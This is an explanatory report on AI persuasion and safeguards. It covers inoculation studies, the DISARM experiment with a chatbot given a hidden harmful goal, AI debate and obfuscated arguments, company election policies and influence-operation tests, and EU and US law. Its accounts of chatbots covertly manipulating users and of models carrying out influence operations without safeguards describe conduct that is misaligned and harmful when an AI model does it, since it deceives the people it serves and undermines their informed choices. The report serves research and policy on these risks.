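The text's benefit roughly halved in eight days. Videos could also remain effective for a month. How long the protection lasted depended mainly on how well people remembered the training, and less on how motivated they were to resist. A second dose of the text helped people remember it better, but the extra protection measured a month after the first dose could have been due to chance. The game's results cover only misleading posts, so they do not show whether players also became more suspicious of accurate ones.

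Even people who recognise a technique may not know whether the claim is true. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which training against emotional manipulation made people better at spotting it. They became better at telling true from false only when they also got a prompt to think about accuracy. A resident who can say "this is an appeal to fear" has put part of her unease into words, but she still has to find out whether the stadium threatens the libraries.

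*AI Watchdog* also notes that most of this evidence comes from posts and other fixed material. Conversations are harder because helpful and manipulative replies can alternate. One experiment involving AI persuasion, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), had people act as a language model in training. Afterwards they were more resistant to potentially manipulative persuasion but viewed ethical AI recommendations more favourably. Better judgement would be expected to produce this pattern, but few of these studies looked for it. The exercise taught people more about AI without changing their trust in it, but neither knowledge nor trust predicted how far they were persuaded, so it is unclear why the exercise worked.

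### Pointing out tactics during a conversation

People don't have to remember their training if a tool comments on each chatbot reply. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested such a tool with 488 Americans, who asked a chatbot for advice on everyday topics. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

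About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, which interrupted after the third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Anyone who clicked on the reply could see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might work on them and the hidden goal it might serve.

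People in the ordinary chat moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, while those who used DISARM moved 3.3 points. This is the largest reduction among the safeguards described here, but Smith and colleagues did not separate the effect of the tags from the effect of the opening notice. In the British experiment, telling people about a chatbot's intentions had a large effect without tags.

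Before each reply, the chatbot had to plan which tactic it would use, if any, and DISARM took its tags from that plan. A real manipulator would not provide one. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels barely matched theirs. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes having a second AI watch the conversation for manipulation, but that AI would also have to recognise manipulation without seeing the first AI's plan.

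An unreliable detector could discredit honest advice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are manipulative, and a detector catches 40 of them but also flags 10% of the 950 honest ones. Of its 135 flags, 95 (about 70%) would be false alarms. Smith and colleagues did not test an honest chatbot, so their experiment does not show whether the people who resisted bad advice could still accept good advice.

To see how people resisted, the researchers classified all 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent. About 40% went along with the chatbot, 28% argued with the content of its advice and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. One person, for example, just asked for citations. Many people could evidently state an objection, but it is unclear whether the tags helped, because the researchers did not classify messages from the ordinary chat. People who more often argued with the content were swayed slightly less,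 though this may be because stubborn people argue more.

### A second AI that argues the other side

An opponent can explain to a listener what is wrong with a reply, whereas a tag can only flag that something is. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, and the listener only has to recognise a good objection, not think of it.

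The stadium voter would have an AI to search for her. It would have reason to look for the tax exemption the mayor left out, whereas a fact-checker would only check what he said.

Early tests of debate had mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had more success with debaters who could read a text that the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when debaters lacked this advantage, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

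Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. Consultancy resembles a conversation with a persuasive chatbot. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. People who already held mainstream beliefs benefited most, although they had fewer mistaken beliefs to correct.

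Carro and colleagues chose ten unfamiliar subjects in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultancy instead of a debate, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

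These figures are uncertain because the groups were small. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had 92 people and the consultancy group had 80, so the 9-point gap between their final scores has a margin of error of about 15 points. The debate group also started well below 50%, so if the debate had only confused people and made them guess, their score would still have risen to about 50%. But in another group, who read the debates before a discussion, 63% chose correctly, so guessing probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

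People's confidence ratings are better evidence that they were not just becoming more suspicious. Across these two debate groups, 61% of people were right after reading the debate, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

Discussion afterwards did not improve accuracy, which went from 63% to 62%. Groups did much better on the card puzzle, perhaps because everyone could check that answer during the discussion. Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models did not reliably work either. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

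Debate does more than the other safeguards to close the gap between intuition and articulation, because it puts the objection into words. A listener may still repeat those words without understanding them. Carro and colleagues partly tested this by asking another group a different question on the same subject after the debate. For example, someone who had learned that supersonic airliners once flew should find it easier to judge a claim about a crash involving one. 58% of this group answered correctly, but that result could be due to chance.

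### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate works only if the honest side can identify the error, which may be impossible in a very long argument. Suppose an AI defends the stadium with a 200-step calculation of its economic effects on the city. As far as either debater can tell, each step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the calculation probably contains an error, but neither debater can tell which step is wrong.

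The opposing AI can therefore be fairly sure that the calculation contains an error, but any step it challenges will probably be sound, so the judge will see one challenge after another fail. The opposing AI also cannot win just by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is correct. It is in the same position as the voter who senses that the jobs will not come but cannot explain why.

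Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate intended to limit the problem. One AI breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true, so it does not have to identify the false one. Carro and colleagues used debates of at most 600 words, which are too short to show how people would cope with an obfuscated argument.

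More capable systems may also be harder to supervise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Engels and colleagues' analysis of four supervision methods. Debate had the highest success rate, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger relative to its supervisor.

Many political arguments are much shorter than 200 steps. The objection that the stadium voter missed takes one sentence, and an opposing AI could probably have supplied it straight away.

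## Rules for AI companies and political campaigns

As of December 2026, a political campaign in the EU or the US can generally run a chatbot that argues for only one side if the chatbot's claims are true and the campaign follows some rules on disclosure and personal data. AI companies also set their own rules. OpenAI forbids such chatbots, while Anthropic allows them if they are open about what they are.

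Suppose the mayor from the stadium example is running for re-election, and his campaign sets up a chatbot that texts voters. It introduces itself as an AI working for him. It tells voters that the old ballpark must close and that another city has offered the team a home, but doesn't mention that the team will pay no property tax. Its claims are all true, but they give voters a misleading picture of the deal. This is a good test case because most rules on AI and elections target lies.

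### What companies let campaigns do

Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI banned applications for campaigning and lobbying because it was still working out how effective its tools might be at personalised persuasion. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* now prohibit public-facing campaign chatbots and the production of campaign texts, emails or posts at scale. The rules apply to everyone, not only to official campaigns. They also cover messages tailored to particular groups of voters, even if a person reviews each one first.

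The mayor's chatbot would therefore break OpenAI's rules even if it were honest. But he could ask ChatGPT to help draft a speech with the same two facts and the same omission, because a person would deliver it. OpenAI restricts scale and automation rather than one-sidedness, and says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt. In an October 2026 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, it kept the ban and said it would keep refusing political advertisements.

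Anthropic has loosened its rules on political use. In 2024, it prohibited all political campaigning and lobbying, according to its *U.S. elections readiness*. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced this with a narrower ban on uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Users had complained that the old rule hindered policy research, civic education and political writing.

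Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* forbids false or misleading political information, hidden sponsors, and mass messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin. Any chatbot that talks to the public must disclose that it is an AI. The policy no longer has a separate clause on targeting voters. It would probably allow the mayor's chatbot, unless Anthropic judged the chatbot "misleading" for leaving out the tax exemption. That term could cover much ordinary campaign material.

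A campaign that dislikes one company's rules can try another company. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that Perplexity prohibits political campaigning but xAI has no clear election policy. Google's election statement covered deceptive content in search, advertising and YouTube, but did not discuss how Google stops people from creating such content with Gemini.

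### What models refuse to do

A usage policy limits what customers may do with a model, but it doesn't prevent the model from helping with prohibited uses. Companies therefore also reward models during post-training for refusing harmful requests and helping with legitimate ones. After release, they use software to flag suspicious activity and have staff investigate it.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as creating campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations where someone tried to build a covert influence operation step by step, the models responded appropriately at least 90% of the time.

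Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run such an operation by themselves. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, although Anthropic thinks they would still need substantial human direction.

These tests measure whether a model will help someone deceive the public, not whether it will argue for one side. A model that refused to write campaign material would score lower. Chen, Kalla and Le report in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that the models agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation of their first experiment and all but one of their second. In the exception, Claude discussed both sides.

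The first experiment took place in August 2025, when Anthropic still banned all campaign content. A university study of two policy questions may not have counted as campaigning, but Claude could not reliably tell who was asking or why.

### Why arguing for one side is not misuse

Chen, Kalla and Le describe persuasion as a legitimate and central part of democratic debate, so near-total compliance may not be a failure of safety training, even if it can look like one. They see the danger in particular circumstances, such as foreign interference, the manipulation of vulnerable people and large-scale misinformation.

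A lawyer's closing speech, a union leaflet and a letter to the city council are all one-sided. Audiences expect this, and opponents can supply what is missing. If chatbots refused to help write one-sided arguments, the voter who opposes the stadium subsidy could not get help with a letter against it, while the mayor would still have speechwriters to argue for it.

A company also can't tell much from a request about how someone will use the answer. "Write the best case for the stadium" could come from a student preparing for a debate or from someone running a hundred fake accounts, and the answer might be the same for both. The fake accounts make the second case misuse, and a company is more likely to notice them by monitoring how people use its service than by judging a single request.

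One-sidedness is harder to defend when people expect neutrality. A voter who asks a general assistant about the stadium has no reason to think it works for the mayor, so a hidden instruction to favour the subsidy would deceive her even if every claim were true. OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT not to nudge users by concealing relevant facts. The mayor's chatbot comes with no such promise, but the voter knows it works for the mayor.

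### When a model becomes too manipulative

Some companies also set thresholds for dangerous abilities and test models against them before release. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls a critical capability level. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

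If a model appears close to the threshold, Google DeepMind analyses the risk and plans a response. Before the company releases a model that has reached the threshold, staff must prepare a safety case (a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and an internal body must approve it. The company calls the threshold exploratory and gives no figure for a "substantial" change, so outsiders can't tell from the framework how close Gemini 3 Pro came to the threshold when it changed people's minds in the company's experiments.

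The framework also lets the company consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, since one more model would then add little risk. This is reasonable for one company, but if every company did this, the least careful one would set the standard for all. Google DeepMind says that some measures will protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopt them. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

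OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its system for tracking dangerous AI abilities, originally had persuasion as one of its four main categories. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it was removing persuasion. To qualify for tracking, a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

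The last criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, because opinions tend to change gradually and can change back, though an election result is hard to undo. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even included persuasion among its categories for further research.

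A few months later, the EU asked companies to assess the risk anyway. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how makers of the most advanced models can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that companies following the code must always assess. Companies can choose whether to follow the code, but the Act still requires them to meet their safety duties.

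OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the code, therefore covers harmful manipulation. It defines levels of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks is best handled by monitoring after release. That makes sense for covert campaigns, because their fake accounts appear only once someone is using the model. But monitoring won't show how far a model can change people's minds, and Google DeepMind's experiments suggest a company can measure this before release.

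None of these thresholds would affect the mayor's chatbot. They determine what a company must do before it releases a model and don't restrict the arguments a campaign may make with it.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

EU law applies several rules to campaign chatbots, on different dates. The table supposes that the mayor governs a city in the EU.

| EU rule | Applies from | Effect on the mayor's chatbot |
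|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 | Very unlikely to forbid it |
| Political advertising regulation | 10 October 2025 | Probably requires a named sponsor and restricts targeting |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Requires disclosure |
| Duties for high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 | Will require accuracy, records and human oversight |

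The first rule, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of annual global turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

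Lawyers disagree about how much intent matters. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that legislators widened the original proposal so that a harmful effect is enough, even if nobody intended it. But Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the Commission's guidelines as requiring intent to cause significant harm, at least for purposefully manipulative techniques. The guidelines are not binding, so the courts will have to settle the question.

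The mayor's chatbot would probably pass under either reading. Leaving out the tax exemption might impair a voter's decision, but the harm the guidelines describe is physical, psychological or financial. A lawyer could argue that a bad stadium deal costs every household €1,000. But that loss would occur only if enough other people voted for the mayor and the council approved the deal, so it would be hard to blame on the chatbot.

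The harm condition protects ordinary advertising and advocacy, but it also leaves some clear cases of manipulation outside the ban. For example, the ban might not cover a chatbot that frightened a resident with invented city bankruptcies if he lost no money and suffered no distress.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left this ban in place. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains that the amendment added two prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December. Neither concerns persuasion; Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says they target sexual images of people made without their consent and child sexual abuse material.

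### Disclosure and political advertising in the EU

Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure of chatbots. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the amendment did not postpone the start of the article's duties. But providers of older systems got until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them, though this mark won't help a voter reading a text message on her phone.

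The AI Act requires campaigns to disclose that a chatbot is AI, but not the instructions it was given. This disclosure may not protect voters much. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, an AI label did not make a chatbot less persuasive, but showing people its instructions halved its effect.

The EU's rules on political advertising, Regulation (EU) 2024/900, come somewhat closer. They require political advertisements to carry a label and identify their sponsor, the election they concern and any use of targeting. Online advertisers need people's explicit consent to target them using personal data, and may not profile them by their political opinions. A campaign that scored voters' support from their conversations, as some American campaigns did in 2026, could have trouble using those scores to target advertising in the EU.

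Legislators wrote the regulation with conventional advertisements in mind. Unlike a poster, which has one text that anyone can inspect, a chatbot writes a new text for each voter. A voter could not tell from the label that the chatbot never mentions the tax exemption. The rules also hinder political speech, since Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU before the rules took full effect.

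The AI Act also classes as high-risk any system intended to influence how people vote, except tools that only help campaigns with organisation and logistics. The 2026 amendment delayed the duties for such systems by 16 months. The systems will have to be suitably accurate, but the law does not require them to present both sides.

### Gaps in the US during the 2026 midterms

The US has no general federal law on campaign chatbots, so voters' protection depends on where they live. In California, it has been illegal since 2019 to deceive people online about a bot's artificial identity in order to influence their votes. The law defines "online" in terms of websites and applications, so it may not cover ordinary text messages. More than half the states also have laws on deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video in elections, but these do little about a chatbot that only writes text.

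CBS News reported during the 2026 midterms that most states did not require campaigns to tell voters they were texting with an AI. Some campaigns, including Ace Parsi's in West Virginia, told voters voluntarily. But when CBS News tried a demonstration by Convos.ai, the chatbot introduced itself as "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team", which could easily describe a person. The Trump campaign was not involved. In another demonstration, the chatbot said it was a digital assistant when the reporters asked whether they were talking to a campaign worker.

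Voters also may not realise who will read their answers. Campaigns can receive complete transcripts as well as scores. Parsi used the scores to phone people who strongly disagreed with him, and some may have welcomed the call. But a voter who confides in a chatbot about her family may not expect a campaign manager to read the conversation.

OpenAI supports two federal bills on AI and elections. One would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates, and the other would create voluntary guidelines for election offices. Bernard notes that neither bill appears to place any burden on the companies whose models make the content. Neither would affect the mayor's chatbot, because it makes no false claims and already discloses that it is an AI.

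### The free-speech objection

A US law requiring campaign chatbots to be balanced would raise serious constitutional problems. Federal appeals courts struck down Minnesota's law against false campaign statements in 2014 and Ohio's in 2016. In 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI content about elections. A balance requirement would likely be even harder to defend, because it would prohibit true claims for being incomplete.

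There is also the practical problem that an official would have to decide which facts a campaign must include. The mayor's allies might insist that his opponent's chatbot mention the rival city's offer but see no need for his own to mention the tax exemption.

Supporters of regulation can reply that disclosure adds information without stopping anyone from speaking. American courts have been more willing to accept this argument. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld rules that make political advertisers identify themselves. But in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it protected a woman who handed out anonymous leaflets about a school tax. A law that made campaigns disclose their chatbots would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than one that made every citizen disclose that AI had helped write a post.

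Private conversations also weaken the usual case for relying on opponents to rebut bad arguments. The mayor's opponent can read his leaflets and point out what they omit, but she can't see thousands of text conversations. That is a good reason to require campaigns to publish what their chatbots tell people, and this requirement would not limit what they could argue.

The First Amendment does not bind OpenAI, but the company's ban still affects who can speak. A wealthy candidate can pay people to talk to voters, while a challenger with little money may have only a chatbot. Some voters may also prefer a chatbot to a stranger at the door, and Jessica Alter, who runs a group that provides technology to Democratic campaigns, told CBS News that campaigns should listen to them.

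### Models that anyone can adapt

No company policy can control a model that people run on their own computers. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, and Google DeepMind warns that anyone who has them may be able to remove the model's safeguards. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that even a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, can be highly persuasive.

Such a model is also far too small for the EU's strictest safety duties. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for each token, a word or part of a word. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

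6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

This is about one-fourteenth of the threshold. Although computing power is a reasonable guide to some dangers, it is a poor guide to how persuasive a model is, because the British experiments found that post-training and prompts could matter more than model size.

The best reply is to regulate the campaign instead of the model. The EU's ban on manipulation applies to anyone who uses a prohibited system, and the EU's exemption for open-source AI does not cover banned practices, high-risk systems or the duty to disclose. A campaign is also easy to find. It has a candidate, a bank account and a reputation to protect, and in the US it must send its texts through phone carriers, which already require organisations to register before texting in bulk.

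These rules won't stop a foreign government or an anonymous group that ignores the law. Their main difficulty has been finding an audience, so social networks that remove fake accounts may do more to stop them than rules for models could. The rules of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic still help, because they deny covert groups the most capable models and make them do more of the work themselves.

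### Checking accuracy and balance

Chen, Kalla and Le want governments, AI developers and civil society groups to agree on standards for monitoring persuasive AI, and to keep testing new models. Auditors could start by checking a campaign chatbot's accuracy. Vendors already keep transcripts, so auditors could have fact-checkers rate a random sample of claims from them. If 360 out of 400 claims were accurate, the chatbot's true rate would probably be between 87% and 93%.

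Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries they studied. A uniform standard could therefore be politically awkward, because it could penalise the right more often. Auditors would need to publish their samples and include fact-checkers both sides trust.

Political balance is harder to measure. Anthropic tests whether Claude gives opposing views equal depth and care, and a model scores badly if it defends one position at length and the other in a single sentence. Anthropic reports scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and has published the method and data so that others can repeat the test. It is also working with three outside organisations on a broader review.

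Equal treatment can mislead when the evidence is lopsided. A chatbot that gave the same space and confidence to both sides of the stadium debate would hide that nearly all the studies found little or no benefit. An audit of a general assistant should therefore check whether the assistant represents the evidence fairly and treats both sides with equal care.

A campaign's chatbot would fail any test of balance because its purpose is to take sides, and the mayor's would score perfectly on accuracy. An auditor could learn more by asking the mayor's chatbot whether the team will pay property tax. If it answers honestly, a voter who thinks to ask can find out. If it changes the subject, or cannot answer because the campaign never gave it the information, the auditor can publish that. The mayor would still be free to choose his arguments. His opponent could suggest the questions, since she has the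 most reason to look for what he left out.
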